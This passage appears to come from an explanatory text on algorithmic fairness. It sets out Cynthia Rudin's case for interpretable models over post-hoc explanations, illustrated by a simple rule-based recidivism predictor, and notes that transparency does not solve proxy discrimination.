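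The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Deck and colleagues, she objects that a post-hoc explanation isn't faithful to the original model. She points out that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful features such as those in credit applications.

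One of her example models predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences can see that the model would have made a different prediction for a woman of the same age and record. He can see this without LIME or SHAP, so he doesn't have to wonder whether an explanation matches the model.

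That helps the applicant and the loan officer, and it makes direct use of a sensitive feature much easier to find, but it doesn't solve the problem of proxies. The northern-postcode model has a single rule that anyone can understand, yet an applicant who read it still wouldn't know how far the two groups' approval rates differ.
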